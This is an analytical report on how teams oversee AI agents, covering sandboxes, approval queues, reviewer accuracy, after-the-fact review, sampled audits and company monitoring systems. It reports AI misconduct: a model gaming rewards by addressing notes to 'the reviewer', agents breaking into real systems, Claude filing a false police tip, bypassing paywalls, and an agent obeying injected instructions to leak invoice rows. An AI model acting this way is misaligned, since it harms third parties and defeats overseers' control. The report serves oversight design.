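The software developer Simon Willison thinks coding agents should rely on sandboxes by default rather than on a model's judgement. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) argues that AI-based protections against prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page) are "non-deterministic by nature". A model may block a command today and allow it tomorrow, and nobody can list in advance what it will let through. Willison also found that the default rules let the agent install any software package the project already lists, even if an attacker has tampered with it, as had happened to the LiteLLM package the morning he wrote.

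Anthropic conceded in May that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and that developers should therefore also limit what an agent can do. But when it introduced auto mode, it had objected that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. Fixed permission rules also can't express much of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that people write for Claude Code in plain language and found that the built-in controls could enforce at most about a sixth of them. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, but a permission rule can check only the file's name and location.

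That problem is sometimes avoidable. A later post, *How we contain Claude across products* (Willison, 2026), quotes Anthropic's observation that an agent can't leak credentials that never enter its sandbox. Keeping the password out gives the same protection as the rule, without anyone having to judge the contents of each file.

Fixed limits can fail too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures at their boundaries. A badly drawn limit fails the same way every time, so it is easier to find and fix than a model's occasional errors, but it offers no protection until it is fixed.

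Willison's objection is strongest for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. The agent's accidental errors don't adapt in this way, so a team can weigh a 17% miss rate against the time saved. Even for accidental errors, a sandbox should come first wherever it fits. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In the most common case, the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. The deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. A sandbox that limited the agent to the project folder would have blocked the deletion of the home folder without a model having to judge whether it was safe.

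### Asking when unsure

A system can also escalate by uncertainty, asking for help when it is unsure instead of sorting actions by type. Agents already do some of this. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Auto mode, however, encourages the agent to keep working without such questions.

How much human time this saves depends on how well a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI systems. Each system audited 750 medical cases, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers set a threshold for each system. Answers above it counted as final, and those below it went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

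reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

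The researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on a first set of cases, to leave a margin for error on the second. If they had picked cases for review at random, either system would have needed a clinician for nearly half the cases to reach 81%. Using GPT-5.4's confidence to pick them therefore cut the share of cases needing review by about eight percentage points, and using Sonnet 5's cut it by about 19. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system ranked its own answers, so a company can't use an accuracy table to choose the system that needs the least supervision.

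No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is optimistic given how people performed in other tests. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need them to be right 80% of the time. Relying on a single target can also mislead. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold met the target unless every case was reviewed.

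Using stated confidence to decide when to escalate works better for a medical audit than for an overeager agent. An agent that deletes shared branches because the user said "clean up" isn't unsure. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs the agents had received evidence against their mistake, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooks the evidence has no reason to ask a person, so escalation by uncertainty can supplement a rule about irreversible actions but can't replace it.

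### What if the sorting is wrong?

Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent the rest to a person. Suppose the example team does the same. One reviewer then gets 12 requests an hour, which take up 20% of their capacity, or just over an hour and a half a day. The average wait is 15 seconds. The agents complete about 937 actions a day, 2% fewer than with no approval steps. With two reviewers checking every action, they would complete 729.

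Whether this is safe depends on how many of the harmful actions end up in the 10%. The table shows how many of about 94 harmful actions would get through in 100 working days. It covers a reviewer who catches all the harmful actions they see, 60% of them (the rate for participants in Yan's study), or 13.6% (the rate for Anthropic's 1,053 testers).

| Share of harmful actions sent to the reviewer | Reviewer catches all | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
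|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 37 | 81 |
| 83% | 16 | 47 | 83 |
| Half | 47 | 66 | 87 |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 84 | 88 | 92 |

With an excellent reviewer, the number of harmful actions that get through depends almost entirely on the sorting. But a reviewer like Anthropic's testers would let 81 through even if the sorting were perfect, so the team would do better to improve the reviewing first.

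The 83% row matches the catch rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer in March. If that reviewer blocked the actions itself, 16 harmful ones would get through, compared with 83 if it passed them to a person who approved as readily as the testers did. The testers, who had no warning, refused only 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked. People might take more care over a request that arrives with a warning, but it is safer to block clearly dangerous actions and let the agent look for another way than to ask a person who will probably approve them.

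Sorting errors also repeat, unlike a reviewer's lapses. If a rule classes customer emails as routine, every bad one goes out without review, whereas a tired reviewer would still catch some. The harm can build up quickly if nobody checks that tier. But once somebody notices a bad email, the team can stop the error from recurring by moving customer emails into the tier that needs approval.

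## How can the approvals that remain be made faster and better?

Some actions still need a person's approval before they happen, however well a team sorts them. The team can't take back a filing with a regulator and may not recover a large payment, so an automated reviewer that misses one harmful action in six isn't good enough for those. But the team can change what it asks people to approve, and when.

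### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can write a plan and ask for approval once, before it starts. People seem more willing to reject a plan than a request to approve a single action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

The gap suggests that users are willing to say no when they can judge what they are reading. A plan is in ordinary language and usually arrives when the user has just described the task. But neither figure measures how often users catch dangerous proposals. The 39% may include users who only wanted a different design, and nearly all the permission requests behind the 3% are harmless. Anthropic doesn't report planting dangerous plans to see how many users would refuse them.

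Approving plans instead of individual actions can save a lot of time. Suppose each plan covers an hour of work, or 12 actions, and takes five minutes to review. With one reviewer and random timing, the example team would complete about 800 actions a day, compared with 471 when the reviewer approves every action. The team waits for responses less often, and the reviewer spends less time per action.

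The risk is that the agent departs from the plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows an attacker's instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The task included sending the auditor a file, and the recipient and file name look right, but the user had forbidden sending those rows.

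Software can detect some departures by recording where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 69 of 80 scripted violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of those steps, it detected only 16. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, which adds almost no delay. But the monitor needs a complete record of what the agent does, and with incomplete logs it detected 51.

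An approved plan should therefore require the agent to ask again before doing anything outside it. The plan can also include one or two checkpoints. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents ran from start to finish and left users to inspect the final result, which is too late to stop the agent from sending a file.

### Batching, limits, ranking and other work

Batching means presenting several requests together. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), two of 12 users wanted an agent to group its clarifying questions into one interruption. Suppose a developer needs two minutes at each interruption to remember what the agent is doing, and one minute to review each request. Twelve requests take 36 minutes if they arrive separately and 14 minutes if they arrive in one batch.

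Batching approval requests saves the developer's time but delays the responses. In a batch of 12 requests that come five minutes apart, the first waits 55 minutes for the last. Batching therefore suits actions that the agent can leave pending while it continues working. The developer may also approve a harmful request along with 11 harmless ones in a single click, so the screen should make it easy to refuse individual requests.

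A person can also give permission in advance, within limits. For example, they might let an agent send up to 20 messages to colleagues before five o'clock, which removes the wait and the review for each message. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists similar controls for banks, including caps on the value, number and speed of transactions, and credentials that expire. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that checks whether an earlier approval covers the next action and how much of the budget remains. Its example allows one agent 25 tool calls and caps the whole application's cost at a dollar. A script approved every request in the paper's test runs, so the runs don't show how people would set or use such limits.

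People tend to make standing permissions too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says most of these rules were the very broad kind that auto mode ignores. Limits can also leave gaps. If a company requires approval for orders of €50,000 or more, an agent can place two orders of €30,000 without approval. A cap on the day's total would prevent that.

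Ranking requests by urgency shortens the wait for some but makes the rest wait longer. If 48 requests an hour go to one reviewer who takes them in order, each waits four minutes on average. If a tenth of the requests are urgent and go first, they wait an average of 52 seconds and the others wait four minutes and 21 seconds. If nine in ten are marked urgent, those wait nearly three minutes and the others more than 14. Agents tend to present everything as equally pressing, so it's better to rank requests by their deadlines, or by how much other work they hold up, than to let the agents set the priority.

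An agent can also do other work while it waits, which cuts blocked time but leaves the response wait unchanged. With three reviewers and random timing, the example team completes 787 actions a day if agents stop for each approval. If agents always have other work, the team completes nearly all 960, and each request still waits less than half a minute on average. With two reviewers, these agents would send requests as fast as the reviewers could handle them, and the backlog would tend to grow.

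An agent can work on another task while it waits for approval only if that task doesn't depend on the answer. An agent that assumes it will get approval may have to redo an hour's work after a refusal. The situation may also change between the request and the answer, so Hossain and colleagues recommend checking an action again if its details change after review.

### Do better screens help?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web for a user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

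In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, using a log of the agent's steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent guessed the youth price. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist took nearly nine minutes per task, and the other two took six and a half. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. When people missed an error, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

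The third study compared the original log with a new screen that linked a checklist to the log:

| | Original log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new screen, participants found errors faster but were also more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

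A diagram of the agent's workflow can still help with some errors. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), it gave clearer support when the mistake showed up in the workflow's structure. A diagram could reveal a missing step, for example, but not a guessed ticket price.

These studies asked people to judge finished work, but Hossain and colleagues tested approval before an action. Each of their 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. I calculated the last column below myself, assuming that one in 1,000 requests is harmful and treating the median times as averages.

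| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Review hours per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 10 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 11 |
| Full log, plus the user's instructions | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 16 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 12 |

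Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which took longer to read. The last screen contained the same facts as the full log but stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with it. They also seemed to approve fewer harmful requests, but the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer to four more.

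The false alarms would be a serious problem in normal use. If the example team's reviewers refused 14% of harmless requests, as volunteers did with the last screen, they would refuse about 136 of the 960 actions each day. They would probably refuse fewer than that, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. But they might then also catch fewer harmful requests.

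Review can become both faster and more accurate when the reviewer has a fixed list of things to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people review court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. The software raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Legal requirements give the software specific things to look for, but nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong with a shell command.

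### When nobody answers

In Besanson's design, the system refuses an action if nobody responds in time. If it approved the action instead, more actions would go ahead without review when reviewers are busiest. For a €50,000 purchase order, refusal is usually safer, because the company can order again tomorrow but may not be able to cancel a mistaken order.

An unanswered request should instead count as approval when a bank's agent wants to block a card after a suspicious payment, because a thief could keep spending while the bank waits. Suppose one in five flagged payments is fraudulent and costs €800, while blocking a card by mistake costs €20. Over ten unanswered requests, leaving the cards open costs €1,600 and blocking them costs €160. Hsu and colleagues give card fraud as an example of decisions that software can make within preset rules, without prior approval. The automatic action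 should be narrow and easy to reverse, so the bank should block the card but not close the account.

Sometimes the agent should keep waiting for approval. In Besanson's algorithm, the agent can make a new plan if a person refuses, but its run ends if nobody answers in time. With a ten-minute limit, the developer in the opening example would have returned at 10:45 to find that the run had ended half an hour earlier. The request could have stayed open, because waiting did not make the command more dangerous.

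### What does a second reviewer add?

With random timing, a second reviewer raises the example team's output from 471 actions a day to 729, or 32 more actions for each hour that reviewer is paid. The average wait falls from more than four minutes to 35 seconds. A third reviewer cuts the wait to six seconds but adds only seven actions per paid hour.

A second reviewer can also cover for absences. If two people are each unavailable a quarter of the time, at unrelated times, both are unavailable only about 6% of the time. A second reviewer doesn't help if both people go to the same meetings, or if the second doesn't know the project well enough to judge the request.

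Before hiring more reviewers, the team can try to reduce the number of requests. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that will be blocked or need approval. When reviewers are overloaded, halving requests this way can help more than adding staff. The software still has to enforce the rules, because the agent may misunderstand them.

### Testing whether approvals are real

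Hsu and colleagues propose that banks keep a profile of each agent, stating what it may do and what evidence supports that. A bank could claim that a person approves every material action only if reviewers spend time on requests and sometimes edit or refuse them. If the logs show that reviewers approve requests reflexively, the agent would count as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval for every material action.

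They ask for evidence including approval latency, edit and rejection rates, and sampled review quality. Approval latency is how long people take to approve a request, and it should exclude the response wait, which is the time before anyone opens the request. Otherwise a request that sat unopened during a 40-minute meeting looks like one that somebody studied carefully. Sampled review quality is more informative than the rejection rate because a second person checks whether some of the decisions were right.

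A team can test its reviewer directly by planting requests that should be rejected. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A bank could insert a payment whose account number doesn't match the invoice, and block it automatically if the reviewer approves it. If one in every 100 requests to the example team's single reviewer were a test, the reviewer would see about 94 tests in 20 working days. That is enough to estimate the share of bad requests the reviewer catches to within about ten percentage points, and it would take roughly an hour and a half of the reviewer's time.

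These tests would be ten times as common as real harmful actions, so they may keep the reviewer more alert than usual. The result also depends on which errors the team plants. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer corrected 89% of planted errors that used another company's figure, but only 44–67% of other kinds. Hsu and colleagues note that nobody has yet established what score indicates careful review, or whether the tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff.

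A team should test its reviewers before using their record to decide that an approval is unnecessary. *Counting the Bandages* suggests requiring a number of clean reviews equal to about three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. A team that accepts one harmful action in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean reviews. If harmful actions occur at exactly that rate, a perfect reviewer would find nothing wrong in 3,000 actions only 5% of the time, while a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would do so about two-thirds of the time.

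### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. They must also be made aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems.

This doesn't generally mean approving each action, and a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Hsu and colleagues point out that for other systems, the Act requires human oversight but doesn't define how autonomous a system may be. Besanson's €50,000 threshold is an example of how a company might interpret the law, not something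 the law specifies.

As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. Other high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline also says the Act takes full effect in 2028. The oversight requirements haven't changed, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has mostly just gained time. A coding agent that fixes bugs would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, but a company that sells software for screening job applicants has about a year to show that people can oversee the software effectively.

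## When can a person review the work afterwards?

In asynchronous review, the agent doesn't wait for a person to check its work. The reviewer's options for dealing with a mistake depend on whether the work has already taken effect.

Staged work takes effect only after a person accepts it. An agent can leave an email as a draft, submit code as a pull request, or prepare a payment that the bank holds for a day. With later review, the agent sends the email or makes the payment, and a person checks it afterwards.

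### Staged work

Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started a coding agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review in the morning. At the example team's pace, an agent takes 84 actions in seven hours. If the agent had needed approval for each action, it would have stopped at 10:05 p.m. and waited until the engineer got to work.

Suppose the engineer starts at nine. Staging has saved the agent nearly 11 hours of waiting, but the code has been ready for four hours, and nobody can use it until the engineer has read and accepted it.

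Staging doesn't necessarily save reading time either. Google's developers spent about 40 minutes reviewing each change in 2018. At that rate, three pull requests take two hours to review, while approving 84 commands at one minute each takes less than an hour and a half. But the engineer can read the pull requests in one sitting and see the combined effect of the commands.

Nuro gives its overnight agents tasks with a score, such as reducing the number of cases its self-driving software misses, so an agent can tell whether it is making progress. Without a score, an agent may go further off track before morning. Anthropic published this account to promote its product and did not report how many of the three pull requests the engineer accepted.

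The rejection rate matters most when each change builds on the one before. If a reviewer rejects one change in ten, the third change in a chain has a 19% chance of depending on a rejected one, and the tenth has a 61% chance. An agent that works overnight should therefore have several unrelated tasks instead of one long chain.

A pull request also lets a person review only the code before it takes effect, not the commands the agent ran while writing it. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything inside it. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

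A payment on hold is staged only if it can't go out until a person accepts it. If the bank releases it automatically after a day, it can go out without review, for example because the reviewer is off sick.

### When the action comes first

Later review can prevent lasting harm only if:

time to detect + time to repair ≤ reversibility window

Suppose a company keeps backups for seven days, reviews its agents' work every Monday, and needs a day to restore a file. If an agent deletes a file just after one Monday's review, nobody notices until the next Monday, and the backup expires before anyone can restore the file. The company has to plan for the longest delay before a deletion is noticed, not the average of three and a half days, so it needs to review the work at least every six days.

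Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, staff noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the work. Anthropic went back to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared and discarded three days of training. Without that copy, it might have had to discard much more.

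### What a delay costs

When damage builds up steadily, a team can estimate it by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm = rate of harmful actions × time to discovery × damage per unit of time

If nobody stops them, the example team's agents take an average of 0.96 harmful actions a day. Suppose each harmful action does €1 of damage a minute, day and night, until someone discovers it and immediately fixes the problem. For example, an error that an agent introduced into a billing formula might keep overcharging customers.

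| Time to discovery | Damage from one harmful action | Expected damage from a day's work | Break-even value of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | €10 | €10 | €0.04 |
| One day | €1,440 | €1,382 | €6 |
| Two months (60 days) | €86,400 | €82,944 | €359 |

The last column compares later review with approval steps. With two reviewers and random timing, approval steps reduce output from 960 actions a day to 729. If it takes a day to discover a harmful action, letting the agents run without approval gains 231 actions and costs €1,382 in damage, so it pays if an average action is worth more than €6. If it takes two months, an average action has to be worth €359. This comparison favours approval steps, because it assumes that approvers would have stopped every harmful action.

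Reviewers who look at the work afterwards will miss some too. Suppose they review everything a day later, and whatever they miss comes to light after two months. The average time to discovery is then:

catch rate × 1 day + (1 − catch rate) × 60 days

That is 52 days if reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and about 25 days if they catch 60%, as in Yan's study. Reviewing the work after ten minutes instead of a day would shorten the 52 days by only about three hours, so this team should try to catch more harmful actions before it tries to review sooner. People may catch more once they can see the consequences of an action.

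Many harms don't grow at a steady rate. A leaked password can do most of its damage in the first hour, so finding the leak after a day may be little better than finding it after two months. A deleted file may cause no harm until someone needs it, by which time the backup may have expired. For such harms, the reversibility window is a better guide than the average harm from a delay.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

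OpenAI uses an automated monitor to help review internal coding sessions afterwards. The company said in March 2026, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that the monitor had examined tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff, and none set off an alert at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, people would have needed only about 12 hours a week to review them all.

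Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described broader and faster monitoring. At that stage, the checks came after the agent had acted. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, a stronger model, the requirement covers all tool use.

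Automated systems examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning, and pass possible problems to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

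Up to an hour can therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, even if everyone meets these targets. The example team's ten agents would take 120 actions in that time. Someone can usually still fix a bad edit after an hour, but an agent that is copying confidential data may have finished. The arrangement sensibly favours pausing when the evidence is unclear, but the pause still depends on someone answering the page.

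OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. That is expensive, but a company can buy more computers more easily than it can make people answer prompts faster. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several automated layers followed by a human response. The company wants people to be able to step in before an incident gets worse, so the speed of that response matters as much as what the monitors detect.

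### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

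Two days after telling them, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers similar behaviour on other real websites. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

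The tip was easy to undo because it had ended up as spam, so no investigator had acted on it and the police could delete the record. Nobody at Anthropic had caught it in time. If a detective had followed it up in July, nobody could have recovered the detective's time or undone a phone call to the victim's family. Some of the other actions were harder to reverse. Anthropic can delete data that Claude obtained without paying, but it can't undo the access. The owner of a server may also have to investigate what an agent's commands changed before anyone can repair the server.

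The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Slow discovery would be unsurprising given how Anthropic monitored evaluations that summer. It said in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally used only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts (records of what the agent did) afterwards.

Fortune reports that, in a separate case, Claude submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. An agent can stage its work by filling in a form without submitting it, but something has to prevent the form from going out. Relying on the agent to stop wasn't enough in this case. Software that holds the form until a person accepts it would be more reliable.

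Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, a model under test can't send a false tip to a real police department, even if no one reads the transcript for a long time. But an agent that works for customers often needs the web, so cutting off its access would make it much less useful.

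Anthropic had already moved away from later review for some dangerous behaviour. After its models got into real computer systems during earlier security tests, it introduced an automated check that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Does anyone read the backlog?

The main objection to later review is that people put it off until there is too much to read. At Anthropic, an engineer's agents produce more than 400 hours of reading a week, and nothing stops them when the engineer falls behind.

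With one reviewer and agents that never wait, the example team's backlog grows by 480 actions, or eight hours of reading, every day. If the reviewer starts with the oldest work, an action taken at the end of the tenth day waits ten more working days for review. After two months, the wait is more than 40 working days, even though the reviewer has been busy the whole time. If the reviewer starts with the newest work instead, they review half the actions promptly and never get to the rest.

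Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026 with the environments it uses for reinforcement learning. An environment is a task with an automatic score, and a flawed one can reward a model for cheating. Staff were building environments faster than the company's systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

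Summaries are the simplest way to reduce the reading. The example team's agents do 80 hours of work a day, which takes 16 hours to review. That would fall to between 9 and 12 hours if a person could judge an hour of a coding agent's work from a summary as quickly as participants in the Magentic-UI tests judged a web task. But those participants missed at least a third of the wrong answers, even with the best type of summary. Reviewers also have no reason to look for a harmful action that the summary leaves out.

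An automated first review can save far more time. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases where its models had broken into real systems. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,000 working years. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

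The company had learned of one of those four incidents only by chance. It happened in January, but an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the set that contained it. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Even a fast, accurate automated reader can miss an incident for seven months if nobody gives it the right files.

These searches show that software can reduce an enormous backlog to a number of cases people can review, but they don't show what share of harmful actions the software finds. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with some they hadn't. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because employees report only what they happen to notice.

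People also have to take the flags seriously. If the example team used Anthropic's automated reviewer as a first reader, a person could check the day's flags in about five minutes, but roughly five in six would be false alarms. A reviewer who sees that every day may start to dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

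A team can also limit how much unreviewed work piles up. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and returned those to use only after they were fixed. Stopping new work gave people time to find and fix real faults. But the freeze came after the backlog had formed, and Anthropic improved its tools at the same time, so the pause was only partly responsible for the results.

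A limit that the team sets in advance can keep every review within the reversibility window. If the reviewer takes the oldest work first, the largest safe backlog is:

review rate × (reversibility window − repair time)

Suppose the example team's actions stay reversible for eight working hours and repairs take two, so each action must be reviewed within six hours. One reviewer handles 60 actions an hour, so the agents have to stop when 360 actions are waiting. On the first day they reach that limit after six hours and complete 840 actions. After that, the reviewer's pace limits them to 480 actions a day, compared with the 471 they would complete with an approval step before every action. To get back to 960 a day, the team has to hire a second reviewer or give the first one less to read.

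## How much control does checking a random sample give?

A reviewer who can't read every action can read a random sample. In sampled auditing, the agents never wait, and the team decides how much time a person spends reviewing each day. Checking 5% of the example team's 960 daily actions means reviewing 48 actions, which takes 48 minutes.

Those checks give a rough idea of how often the agents go wrong, and they soon reveal recurring faults. They may also make people more careful, if they know that someone could check. But they can't stop a single irreversible act. If an agent wires €200,000 to the wrong account, there is only a 5% chance that anyone will check the payment, and the check would come after the money has gone.

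### The chance of finding a harmful action

Let p be the share of actions sampled and d the reviewer's catch rate. A harmful action comes to light only if it is in the sample and the reviewer recognises it, which has a chance of pd. If there are k harmful actions, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − pd)^k

Suppose the example team's auditor catches 80% of the harmful actions they look at. People caught a smaller share in the tests of approvers, but an auditor may do better because they aren't holding anyone up and can often see what the action led to. With a 5% sample, pd is 0.04, so the auditor finds one harmful action in 25. The agents take 0.96 harmful actions a day, so the first find comes after about 26 working days on average, and about 24 other harmful actions go unnoticed before then. The team has a one in ten chance of waiting more than 60 working days. If the auditor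 were no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, the average wait would be about 153 working days.

Random sampling doesn't make reviewing more efficient. Checking a twentieth of the actions takes a twentieth of the time and finds a twentieth as many harmful ones. At 48 minutes a day for 26 days, this auditor spends nearly 21 hours per harmful action found, the same as if they read everything.

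Random checks are much better at catching a repeated fault. If a badly worded instruction spoils one action in 50, or about 19 a day, the same 48 daily checks have a 54% chance of finding a case on the first day and a 90% chance within three days. Correcting the instruction then prevents all later cases, so finding one case is worth far more than finding a one-off mistake.

### Checking the riskiest actions more often

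The team can find more harmful actions by focusing its reviews on the riskiest ones. If the riskiest tenth of actions contains 80% of the harmful ones, spending all 48 reviews there covers half of those 96 actions. The auditor then finds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%, of all harmful actions, compared with 4% under random sampling. The first find comes after a little over three days.

This depends on the sorting being right. Nobody would review the other 864 actions, so the team wouldn't learn if it had put a dangerous kind of action among them. The team could instead have the auditor review 40 actions from the risky tenth and eight chosen at random from the rest. The auditor would still find 27% of harmful actions. If a software update began to spoil one in 20 of the supposedly safe actions, the eight daily checks would find a case in about three days on average.

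*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for checking whether people still understand research that AI has done. Auditors would choose many cases at their own discretion or because automated measures suggest that no person has reviewed the work. They would pick others at random, or at random within each part of the organisation, to track trends.

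An auditor who checks risky actions at a higher rate than others has to weight the results before estimating an overall error rate. If the auditor checks 40 of 96 risky actions and eight of the other 864, each harmful action found represents 2.4 actions in the risky group and 108 in the other. If the auditor finds one in each group on the same day, the unweighted estimate is that 4% of actions are harmful, while the weighted estimate is 11.5%. Nearly all of the weighted estimate comes from the one harmful action found in the larger group, so the team should collect several weeks of checks before relying on it.

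### What does a clean sample show?

Suppose the auditor checks 300 random actions over about a week and finds no faults. The rule of three, which *Counting the Bandages* uses to set a number of clean reviews, also works in reverse. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives an upper limit on the error rate, which here is 1% with 95% confidence.

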